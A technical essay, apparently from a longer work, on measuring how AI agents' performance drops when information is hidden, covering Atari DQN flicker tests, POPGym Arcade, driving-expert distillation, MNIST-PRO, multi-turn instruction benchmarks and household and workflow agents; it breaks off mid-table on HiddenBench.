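The deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learned to play many Atari video games from the picture on the screen. A single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN receives the last four. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, built a recurrent version that receives one picture at a time and carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. They trained both programs on nine games with complete screens, then tested the best network of each kind, without further training, on the same games with a flickering screen that goes blank at random.

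Both programs lost much of their score, but the recurrent one kept a larger share of it at every level of flicker. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Hausknecht and Stone averaged the percentage of the original score over nine games. The original scores were negative in two of those games, which makes a percentage hard to interpret.

The drop also has two possible causes, missing information and unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If each screen is blank half the time, at least two of DQN's four input screens are visible in 11 cases out of 16, which is usually enough to work out where a ball is heading. But all four are visible in only 1 case out of 16, so DQN nearly always receives an input unlike any it was trained on, even though the information it needs is often there.

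Hausknecht and Stone also trained networks from scratch on the flickering games. The table compares these with networks trained and tested on complete screens.

| Game | Recurrent, complete screens | Recurrent, flickering | Non-recurrent, complete screens | Non-recurrent, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 414 | 519 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 618 | 6,923 | 1,686 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 1,739 | 2,363 | 1,824 |
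| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,032 | 1,070 | 1,010 |

The loss from flicker ranges from nothing in Asteroids to 86% of the recurrent program's score in Frostbite, so no single correction would convert scores on complete screens into scores on flickering ones. The ranking of the two programs doesn't transfer reliably either. In Frostbite, the recurrent program scores more than five times as much as the non-recurrent one with complete screens, but about the same with flickering ones. Across ten flickering games, recurrence made a statistically significant difference in only two, helping in Pong and hurting in Beam Rider.

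The recurrent network therefore performed better when flicker appeared only in testing, but had no general advantage when both networks had trained with it. Hausknecht and Stone also tested the reverse transfer in Pong. A recurrent network trained on flickering screens played better as more of the screens became visible, and almost perfectly when all of them were.

### Ten games in two versions

A good score on a partially observable task doesn't prove that an agent remembers anything. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) found that networks without memory rivalled networks with memory in some of the mazes in *POPGym*, a collection of 15 partially observable tasks. Following a wall is a good way to explore many mazes, and it requires no memory. Without a fully observable version of the same maze, a tester can't tell how much the hidden information mattered.

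POPGym Arcade, the benchmark for which Wang and colleagues introduced the term "observability gap", provides fully and partially observable versions of ten games, each with three difficulty levels and two picture sizes. Both versions of a game have the same rules, underlying state, picture size and five commands, so the same network design can play either. They differ only in what the picture shows. In Navigator, for example, the player has to reach a treasure without touching explosives. The full version always shows the treasure and explosives, while the partial version shows them only at the first step. In CartPole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and after the first step the partial version shows speeds but not positions.

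The designers intended that a player with perfect memory could reconstruct the full picture, so that the best possible score would be the same in both versions. The unavoidable loss would then be zero, and any gap would come from the agent. Five people who tried Navigator averaged 0.94 in both versions at the two lower difficulty levels, which supports this. In Skittles, where the player dodges falling blocks that flicker, the best possible scores match only approximately, because a block may stay invisible until it is too late to dodge.

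In some of these games, even the "full view" is incomplete. In Battleship, it shows the earlier hits and misses but not the ships, while the partial view shows only the mark under the player's cursor. An agent could therefore have no gap between the two versions and still be poor at deciding where the ships are likely to be.

Wang and colleagues add a second measure, called memory bias, for the effect that a memory component has on an agent that doesn't need it. Write $f$ for the memory and $\pi$ for the rest of the network. Then

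$$\text{Bias} = J_{\text{full}}(f,\pi) - J_{\text{full}}(\pi).$$

Each $J$ is the score of a network trained on the version in question, so $(f,\pi)$ stands for a design and not for one finished agent. Subtracting the observability gap from $J_{\text{full}}(f,\pi)$ gives the score with a partial view:

$$J_{\text{part}}(f,\pi) = J_{\text{full}}(\pi) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}.$$

A network with a partial view can score badly because its memory fails to recover the hidden information, or because adding memory made the whole network harder to train.

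### Why the score with a partial view misleads

Wang and colleagues trained seven memory architectures, five times each:

- a transformer, which looks back over a window of stored inputs;
- a linear transformer, which compresses that window into a running summary;
- the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network;
- MinGRU, a simplified GRU;
- the linear recurrent unit (LRU);
- the gated delta network (GDN);
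- a test-time training (TTT) network, which adjusts some of its own weights as it plays.

All seven had a connection that bypassed the memory, so they could in principle operate without using it. The table gives results for five of them and for a network without memory. The averages are calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues publish for each game and difficulty level, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

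| Network | Full view | Partial view | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.23 | – |
| LRU | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| GDN | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| TTT | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.26 |

The network without memory ranks first on the fully observable games and fourth on the partially observable ones. The five networks with memory rank in almost the same order on both. The fully observable ranking is therefore a fair guide for comparing networks with memory, but a tester who used it to choose among all six would pick one that performs poorly when information is hidden.

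Wang and colleagues compare MinGRU and GDN to show why a score with a partial view isn't enough. The two models score almost the same, at 0.471 and 0.469, but GDN has a worse bias and a smaller gap between its scores with full and partial views. The researchers suggest that GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but that something else about it lowers its score.

That may be right, but the averages alone can't show it. When two networks score the same with a partial view, any difference in their gaps must, by the formula, match the difference in their biases. The averages show only that GDN did worse with a full view. The individual games are more informative. In CartPole at the hardest level, MinGRU falls from 0.88 to 0.54 when the positions disappear, while GDN falls only from 0.91 to 0.87, so GDN does recover the hidden state better there. In Navigator at the middle level, on its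 original scale from −1 to 1, MinGRU falls from 0.74 to 0.25, while GDN goes from −0.42 to −0.29. GDN has no meaningful gap there because it never learned the game. TTT's tiny average gap has much the same explanation, as does the oblivious agent's gap in the tiger problem.

The average bias also hides differences between games. It is negative for all seven architectures, which Wang and colleagues describe as a penalty for having a memory. But the LRU network's average is negative only because of Tetris, which none of the memory networks learned to play. Without Tetris, it would be +0.02.

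In further experiments on Battleship and Minesweeper, adding memory layers beyond a certain point tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the stored summary tended to reduce the gap. A designer can therefore use the two measures to decide what to change, which wouldn't be possible with a single score.

### Memories of things that don't matter

To see what the networks were remembering, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly earlier pictures influenced a network's value estimates, which are its predictions of the total reward still to come. Write $Q(a)$ for the estimate for action $a$ at step $n$, and $o_t$ for the picture at an earlier step $t$. The share of influence belonging to that picture is

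$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(a) \rVert_1}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{o_t} Q(a)$ says how much the estimate would change if the pixels of that picture changed slightly.

Pictures from the first two thirds of a game had a substantial share of the influence in every game and with every memory architecture, even though the current picture in a fully observable game contains everything relevant to the future and so should have all the influence. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. They think the networks may have overfitted to the sequences of events that their own play produces. For example, if an agent always approaches a treasure by the same route, the route predicts the reward just as well as the agent's position does, and training does little to make the network rely on one rather than the other.

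A network like this can score well in a fully observable test, where it follows its usual routes. To see how it responds to something unusual, Wang and colleagues recorded games, added noise to a single earlier picture and recalculated the network's choices. In CartPole, the noise could still change the LRU network's action 50 or even 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few pictures of a game without altering any of them also changed later choices, so the cause must lie in the network's memory and not in the part that interprets pictures.

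If its sensors were informative, an agent with a correct belief state would soon recover from one bad reading, because new observations would outweigh it. DQN has a cruder protection, which is that it drops every frame after four steps. Yet the recurrent Atari program kept more of its score than DQN did when screens went blank, so a lasting disturbance need not lower the score much. Wang and colleagues replayed recorded games, which shows that the network would have chosen differently but not how many points it would have lost. They also haven't shown that smearing causes the negative memory bias, and they didn't test language models.

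A short visual glitch may cause a failure long after the picture has returned to normal, so a deployment log that records only the moments around the failure could miss the cause.

### When the full view is no ceiling

A trained agent can score higher with a partial view than with a full one, even though the best possible score is never lower with a full view. In Battleship at the hardest level, the LRU network scored 0.47 with a full view and 0.60 with a partial one, so a trained agent's full-view score is not a reliable ceiling for agents that see less.

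*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* reports that such reversals are common in a popular set of simulated robot tasks. The researchers hid either the positions or the speeds of a robot's joints. More often than not, a recurrent network with the partial data outperformed a memoryless network that received both. The difference was clear for two of the robots, Ant and Walker, when only positions were visible.

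The researchers had changed both the agent's information and its type of network here. In theory, an agent that sees the full state needs no memory, but a recurrent network may still be easier to train well, regardless of how it uses past information. In several tasks in their own benchmark, POBAX, the researchers gave the full-state agent a recurrent network too, because it scored better that way.

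A trained agent's score with a full view is therefore a lower estimate of $J^*_{\text{full}}$, the best score possible with a full view. If an agent with a partial view scores higher, the full-view agent was poorly trained, and the tester should raise the estimate. The mistake matters most when the partial-view agent scores lower, because the scores then give no sign of it. Suppose a full-view agent scores 0.6 because of weak training, and a partial-view agent scores 0.58. The partial-view agent looks almost perfect, although a better-trained agent might reach 0.9 with the same partial view.

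POBAX tries to avoid this by including only "memory improvable" tasks, in which agents with more state information do better than roughly similar agents with less. The gap has to appear under the benchmark's recommended settings, since details such as network width can change the results considerably. In the chosen tasks, three learning methods with memory all scored between the agent with less information and the reference with more. POBAX is therefore a sound way to compare methods of building memory, but it can't be used to estimate how often a full-view score is a ceiling in general, because the researchers selected tasks in which it would be one.

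The reference doesn't need to see everything. In RockSample, a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, the reference agent sees the latest reading for each rock, so it doesn't have to remember readings, but it is still as unsure as an agent with perfect memory would be. In Battleship, the reference is the calculated average score of a strong strategy that doesn't know where the ships are. Both are fair references, unlike an agent that could see the ships.

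### A driving expert that sees too much

Many driving programs learn by expert distillation, in which a student with only sensors imitates an expert that sees the true state. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied this in the simulator CARLA. They started with an expert called PDM-Lite, which follows written rules and receives the exact position, speed and acceleration of every road user. The student was a neural network that had cameras and a laser scanner and learned from recordings of the expert.

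An expert like this can teach a student bad habits that don't show up as faults when the expert itself is tested. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student sees a car braking for no visible reason. If the expert squeezes through a gap because it knows the exact speed of an oncoming car, the student learns to do the same without being able to judge the speed.

Nguyen and colleagues made a new expert that ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and accounts for darkness and weather when deciding what is visible. It also drives more slowly in poor visibility, brakes for visible hazards nearby and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and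 shrinks with each infraction.

| Driver | Long routes, about 2 km | Short routes, about 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| Restricted expert | 73 | 96.8 |
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Student of the restricted expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |

On the long routes, the two experts tie, but their students' scores differ by half. A tester who knew only the experts' scores would have no reason to prefer either as a teacher. The experts do drive differently. The original completes 100% of the long routes, while the restricted expert completes 93% and incurs correspondingly fewer penalties. Because the restricted expert is both less well informed and more cautious, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the difference between the students.

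Results on the short routes would have been a poor guide to results on the long ones. The original expert outscores its student by 13 points on the short routes and by about 50 on the long ones, where the penalties have more time to accumulate.

Those 50 points can't be attributed to observability alone, because the expert and the student are different programs. Removing one component from the student's network raised its score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7 without changing its sensors or its teacher. A later experiment better isolates the effect of the sensors by comparing students of one design, which scored 43 with cameras alone, 52 ± 7 with a laser scanner added, and 54 ± 5 with radar as well. The best student, with a larger network and a different camera set-up, reached 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and expert to the limits of learning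 from recordings, in which small errors accumulate and the student has no examples of how to recover from them.

A student might also protect itself by estimating its own uncertainty. One method trains several networks to make the same prediction and uses their disagreement as the measure. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of students that learn to drive with a privileged teacher, shows that this method fails when objects are hidden from view and the networks predict raw observations. The networks can all predict the same next sensor readings even when a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van.

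Privileged information can also help when the agent has no expert to copy. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, train the agent to predict the extra information from its own history, which makes its memory more likely to retain information about the hidden facts. In tests that included flickering Atari games, the method improved learning speed and final performance on many tasks but worsened performance on some others. The extra information may include details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the task.

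### Agents that never trained on the hidden version

For an agent that people have trained and tested only in full view, the separately trained networks of POPGym Arcade and POBAX answer a slightly different question from the one a tester has. Let $A$ be the score of a network trained and tested with a full view, $B$ the score of that same network when part of the state is hidden, and $C$ the score of a network trained and tested with the state partly hidden. Then

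$$A - B = (A - C) + (C - B).$$

The tester wants to know $A - B$, but Wang and colleagues measure $A - C$. The difference between the two, $C - B$, is what training on the hidden version would have added.

That remainder can be by far the larger part. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't improve the score when the tiger is visible, so a network trained that way may play like the guesser when the tiger is hidden. If training with the tiger hidden would have produced the patient agent, $A - C$ is 4.84 and $C - B$ is 50.16.

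When separately trained networks show a small gap, the task can be learned from the available information, and this network design can learn it. This helps someone who can retrain the agent before deployment, and it can show which sensors or how much memory to add. It doesn't establish a limit on how badly an agent will do without retraining. The driving students don't establish one either, since they trained on sensor data from the start.

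Measuring $B$ takes no additional training. In POPGym Arcade, a tester could hide part of the picture in the middle of a game, because the fully and partially observable versions use the same format. The most direct evidence here is still Hausknecht and Stone's tests on nine Atari games, which used networks that had each learned one game and had never seen a blank screen.

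## Language and multimodal models given full or partial information

People use a language model for tasks it wasn't trained on in exactly that form, so a tester can give the same trained model fully and partially observable versions of a task and measure how much its performance drops. The drop varies widely between tests. Accuracy fell by more than half when models read digits through a small window, and scores fell by about two fifths when models received an instruction in pieces. But a pair of simulated household agents succeeded almost as often when they had to find the objects they needed as when they knew where everything was.

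### Reading a digit through a small window

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to test image recognition. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a paired test for ten multimodal models (language models that also accept images). In the full version, the model sees a 224×224-pixel picture and names the digit. In the partial version, it sees only a 64×64-pixel window, which starts at a random position, and the rest of the picture is grey. On each turn, the model either moves the window 32 pixels in one of four directions or gives its answer, which ends the game. All its earlier views stay in the conversation. At a harder level, the picture contains two digits side by side, and the model must name both in order. Each model played 100 games at each level.

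A model may take up to 36 steps with one digit and 78 with two, which is enough to view the whole picture, and using the steps carries no penalty. An ideal agent would view all of it, combine what it saw and answer as well as if it had seen the whole picture at once. The unavoidable loss is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the observability gap comes from the agent.

| Model | One digit, whole | One digit, window | Steps used | Two digits, whole | Two digits, window |
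|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 53% | 7.3 | 97% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 75% | 8.2 | 97% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 64% | 9.5 | 96% | 28% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95% | 50% | 10.5 | 89% | 16% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 94% | 23% | 16.0 | 90% | 0% |
| Claude 5 Opus | 93% | 49% | 12.3 | 91% | 17% |
| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 13% | 2.8 | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89% | 29% | 4.6 | 87% | 0% |
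| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 37% | 5.7 | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% | 30% | 10.3 | 62% | 0% |

(The steps are averages for the one-digit games.)

With one digit, average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 42.3%. The drop ranged from 23 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 78 points for GLM-4.6V, which did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. As with the flickering Atari games, no single correction would have produced a usable forecast.

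The ranking carried over better. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two one-digit columns and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 50}{10 \times 99} = 0.70.$$

Most of this correlation comes from the three Gemini models, which take the top three places in both columns. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only 0.21. For example, Claude 5 Sonnet beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 94% to 88% with the whole picture but loses by 23% to 37% with the window. The whole-picture scores are also so close that chance probably decided several of the places.

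A whole-picture test can also mislead a tester about which settings to use. Toh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at higher reasoning effort, which lets it compute longer before answering. With the whole picture, this raised its score from 88% to 92% for one digit and lowered it from 82% to 79% for two. With the window, in a variant of the test with the same glimpses, its score rose from 37% to 56% for one digit and from 1% to 29% for two. A tester who saw only the whole-picture results would have concluded that the extra computing was hardly worth paying for.

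Accuracy also rose with the size of the window. In the same variant, Gemini 3.7 Flash identified 3% of two-digit pictures with a window 32 pixels wide, 22% with 64 pixels and 74% with 128. An observability gap therefore depends on the sensor as well as the model.

### Looking, remembering, interpreting and stopping

A model that answers wrongly in the window test may have looked at too little of the picture, lost track of what it saw, or misread a picture it had put together correctly. To find out which, Toh and colleagues used finished games in which the model saw only its current glimpse and had to rely on its own written notes for the rest. They pasted all the glimpses from each game into their correct positions on a canvas and asked the same model for a new answer. The canvas contained nothing the model hadn't already seen, so any improvement came from having the pieces put together for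 it.

| Model and task | Whole picture | Canvas of its own glimpses | During the game, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Opus, one digit | 93% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude 5 Opus, two digits | 91% | 67% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, one digit | 98% | 81% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, two digits | 97% | 51% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one digit | 88% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, two digits | 82% | 6% | 0% |

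With two digits, Claude 5 Opus loses 24 points between the whole picture and the canvas, and another 54 between the canvas and the game. It had uncovered about 80% of the digits' strokes, so its main problem was combining what it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol loses nearly everything in the first step, because it had uncovered only about 43% of the strokes. Both models score badly during the game, but a designer should give Opus a better memory and make Sol search more thoroughly. (The first step also includes any trouble a model has with reading a picture that has grey gaps in it.)

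The researchers tested interpretation separately by having one model read another's canvases. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort correctly read 66.5% of the one-digit canvases from its own games, while Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly read 84.3% of them. In games with two digits and written notes, having Gemini read Sol's canvases raised accuracy only from 26% to 33%, because Sol had seen parts of both digits in 38% of the games. Gemini read 86.8% of those canvases correctly and none of the others, which gives an overall accuracy of $0.38 \times 86.8\% = 33\%$.

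When the models could look back at all their glimpses, Sol read 59% of its own two-digit canvases correctly and Gemini read 41% of its own. When Gemini read from Sol's glimpses, it got 74% right. Sol was better at looking and Gemini was better at reading, which neither a whole-picture test nor the overall score with a window would have shown.

Several models also stopped too soon. GLM-4.6V answered after fewer than three steps on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol after fewer than six, although each could take 36. Toh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the shapes of digits so well that they become confident after seeing part of a stroke. In 323 of 1,600 two-digit games, the model named only one digit, and in 238 of those it had never seen any part of the other. Typically it had found one digit, reached a nearly blank area, mistaken this for the end of the picture and stopped with most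 of its steps unused.

Looking more is not enough on its own, however. Claude 5 Sonnet took the most steps but came second to last in the one-digit games. Even when models had uncovered more than three quarters of both digits, they named the pair correctly only 26% of the time. Some models held on to early mistakes. The researchers examined 39 failed games by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model had recorded a wrong digit in 17 of them and kept it to the end in 15 of those.

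*SeekerGym* (2026) measures a similar stopping skill in agents that gather information from text. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers on machine learning to test how much of the relevant information an agent finds and how well the agent estimates that share. The agents' estimates were imperfect but useful after calibration, which uses errors on earlier cases to put a range around each new estimate. Results varied more by document than by model, so a ranking of models based on a few topics may be unreliable.

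Tools can make up for a poor memory if the model uses them. When Toh and colleagues let Gemini 3.7 Flash write files and run code, its score rose from 75% to 88% with one digit and from 47% to 63% with two. Without being told how to use the tools, it wrote programs that pasted its glimpses onto a canvas. GPT-5.6 Terra had the same tools but stayed at about 30% with one digit. When the researchers gave it a memory that lasted from game to game, it wrote down a similar procedure but used it in only about 2% of games. A competence model for partially observable tasks should therefore describe the model together with its tools, and tests should check whether the model uses them.

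### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

In a conversation, what the user wants is often the hidden part of the state. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into short pieces. The first gives the general aim, and each of the others adds a detail. In one original instruction, the user asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, and gives the rates and the target later.

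The researchers tested 15 models, all older than those in MNIST-PRO, on six kinds of task: Python code, database queries, function calls, arithmetic problems, table captions and document summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could ask a question, discuss the task or attempt an answer at any point. A correct attempt ended the conversation as a success. Otherwise, it continued until the pieces ran out.

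Splitting an instruction also changes its wording and might lose information. To check for this, Laban and colleagues ran a control that gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. The models kept 95% of their original score with the list but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time, so the loss comes mainly from the gradual delivery. By the last turn the model has everything that was in the list, so an ideal agent could ignore its earlier replies and do just as well. As with the digits, almost none of the loss is unavoidable.

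Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, so they could separate the loss in performance into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the difference between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Delivering the instruction in pieces lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, with good and bad runs of the same instruction differing by about 50 points. They conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become much less reliable.

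That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, scored 100 or 0. In ten runs, two successes are enough to make the 90th percentile 100, and two failures are enough to make the 10th percentile 0. So a model that drops from eight successes to two has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 both before and after. For an agent that gets one attempt in deployment, the average success rate is more useful.

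The ranking carries over better for some tasks than for others. Calculated from the published scores for the 15 models, the rank correlation between whole and piecemeal instructions is 0.95 for Python code but only 0.54 for function calls. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Code, whole | Code, in pieces | Function calls, whole | Function calls, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
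| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 | 33.3 |
| Command A | 72.0 | 44.9 | 98.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4 | 21.7 | 82.9 | 45.5 |

When instructions for function calls are given in pieces, the small Llama model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led it by 15 points when the instructions were given whole. This is probably partly because 11 of the 15 models scored above 88 on function calls with whole instructions, so most scores were close together. Whole-instruction scores for code, by contrast, ranged from 19 to 99. A fully observable test that nearly every model passes poorly predicts how models will rank on the partially observable version.

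Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own earlier attempts. In a further experiment on four of the tasks, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the pieces in the first message, 59.1 when it got them over several messages, and 76.6 when the last message repeated them. Even with the repetition, it scored 14 points lower than when it had everything at the start, so an agent that has acted on incomplete information doesn't necessarily recover fully when the rest arrives.

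### Repetitions on newer models

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original experiment. Some of the models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran five models on 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task. When the instructions came in pieces, scores on a 0-to-1 scale fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3 14B. Grok had the best score with whole instructions but Luna lost the least, so, as Li and colleagues point out, a strong score on whole instructions doesn't guarantee a small loss. The ranking may still carry over,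 because the largest and smallest losses differ by less than 0.09. A model that leads another by more than that with whole instructions will still lead with pieces.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss in score. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss. Replacements as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

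Removing an agent's earlier replies had a small effect on average, but large effects in both directions on different tasks. It raised the score for function calls by 0.22 and lowered the score for code by 0.13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. On the pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found the same problem in systems that search for relevant text before they answer. Every search method had a lower average score when the question came in pieces, and how well a method did on whole questions didn't predict how much its score dropped. One cause is outside the language model, since splitting a question changes which documents the search finds, even if the meaning stays the same.

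### Household agents that succeed anyway

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict*, found almost no loss of success in a very different task. They used PARTNR, a set of simulated household jobs such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. A robot and a simulated human work together on each job but can't talk to each other, and each is controlled by its own copy of the same language model. In the fully observable version, both always know where every object is. In the partially observable version, they know the rooms and furniture but have to find the objects. The researchers ran both versions of 1,000 jobs with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

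| | Llama 70B, locations known | Llama 70B, locations hidden | Llama 8B, locations known | Llama 8B, locations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 76.9% | 76.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| Simulator steps | 1,742 | 3,056 | 2,383 | 4,214 |
| Unnecessary rearrangements, as a share of all actions | 35.6% | 39.4% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

When the two agents also pooled their knowledge of objects each time they were in the same room, the larger model completed 76.9% of the jobs, the same as with full information, but still needed 3,041 steps. Each version ran only once, and the difference between two of these success rates has a standard error of about two points, so the larger model may have lost nothing or as much as four or five points. Even the smaller model's loss of 3.8 points could be due to chance. Either way, the losses are far smaller than in the other two tests.

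Whether performance carries over here depends on whether time counts. If a tester subtracts one point for every 100 simulator steps, the larger model scores $76.9 - 17.4 = 59.5$ with the locations known and $76.0 - 30.6 = 45.4$ with them hidden, so the gap grows from about one point to about 14. An owner who wants the dishes put away by evening may not mind the extra time, but one who is waiting for medicine would.

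Unnecessary rearrangements were one of the main faults, and most of them occurred even when both agents knew where everything was, so a tester could have predicted this problem from the fully observable version. Another problem was much harder to see in that version. When the locations were hidden, the simulated human often kept working after the robot had finished. Szlatincsán and colleagues measured this by the share of an agent's planning that took place after its partner had stopped. For the smaller model, the human's share was 14.5 points higher than the robot's when the locations were hidden, but 1.8 points lower when they were known.

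### Why the tests disagree

The household result is probably due to how much of the work the designers left to the model. Stronger models don't explain it, because the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and are far weaker than most of the models that failed to read digits through a window.

| | Digit through a window | Instruction in pieces | Household jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent gets missing facts | Chooses each movement of the window | Waits for the user or asks | Gives a command to search a room |
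| Who keeps track of them | The model | The model | A separate program |
| What acting too early costs | The game, if the answer is wrong | Later answers may build on the mistake | Usually only time |

In the household study, the model only has to name a room, and a ready-made program searches the furniture there. The simulator identifies every object correctly. Another program keeps a list of everything the agent has seen and gives the model a summary each time it plans. If the job involves a plate and there is no plate on the list, the model can easily tell what is missing. It also has plenty of time. Each agent may use up to 20,000 simulator steps and 50 rounds of planning, and the larger model needed about 3,000 steps and 16 rounds.

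The canvas experiments support this explanation, because there too a program did the remembering for the model. With two digits, Claude 5 Opus went from 13% to 67% when it received its glimpses combined in a single picture, which showed nothing it hadn't already seen. But nobody has run the household jobs without the list of objects, so we don't know how much of the success depends on it. A robot with an unreliable camera would also have to cope with mistaken entries in the list.

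The larger Llama model also failed nearly a quarter of the jobs with full information. If the jobs it could do were mostly simple, it may have had enough time and planning rounds left to search for the objects too. In the digit test, by contrast, the task is almost trivial when the whole picture is visible, so nearly all the difficulty comes from hiding it.

It therefore helps testers to ask which parts of the work the deployed agent must do itself. If a program handles the searching, identifying and remembering, the success rate from a fully observable test may be a good forecast, as long as there is enough time. A model that has to do these things itself needs to be tested on them.

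### Side effects that the agent doesn't see

In the household jobs, the agent can tell that an object is missing, but business software can hide changes that an agent has no reason to look for, including some it caused itself. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other records. When an agent changes one record, hidden rules may change others, and the reply it receives doesn't show those changes.

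In one version of the benchmark, the agent also receives an audit log of the changes that follow each action. The log records the changes but not the rules that caused them, so the task is still partially observable. Comparing results with and without the log therefore shows how much the log helps, which may be less than full observability would.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a hidden rule can lead an agent to violate company policy. The agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee, which triggers a hidden rule that changes the equipment's priority, but the reply the agent receives doesn't show the change. The agent then transfers the equipment, which the policy would have allowed at the old priority but forbids at the new one.

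To prevent such mistakes, Gao and colleagues built a system that looks for contradictions between what an agent expected and what it later observed. The system proposes a hidden rule to explain each contradiction, tests it in a fresh copy of the software, and adds it to the agent's knowledge if the evidence supports it. Across four language models, agents using this system completed 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks without breaking policy than agents using the best competing method for learning from experience.

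Their system also includes a program that checks every action against company policy before the agent takes it. Such a program can make no errors when given current records and still approve a forbidden transfer when given outdated ones. Testers who check a safeguard with complete records should therefore retest it with only the information it will have in deployment.

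## Information divided between agents and users

In the digit test and the household jobs, agents could find missing facts by looking. With information asymmetry, someone else knows the missing facts or has them in their files. If a customer at the café can't drink milk, the robot can't see this with a camera. It could find out by asking, but it may have no reason to ask, and the customer, who hasn't seen the recipe, may not think to mention milk.

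If everyone wants the same result and can talk freely, the unavoidable loss is zero. They could tell each other everything they know, then decide as well as a single agent that had all that information from the start. If a group does worse, the cause is how its members communicate or reason.

### Choosing an evacuation route

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions for language models. In one, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

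| Destination | What all four leaders know | What only one leader knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels have supplies | The river is just below the bridge (leader 1); a dam upstream is about to release water (leader 2) |
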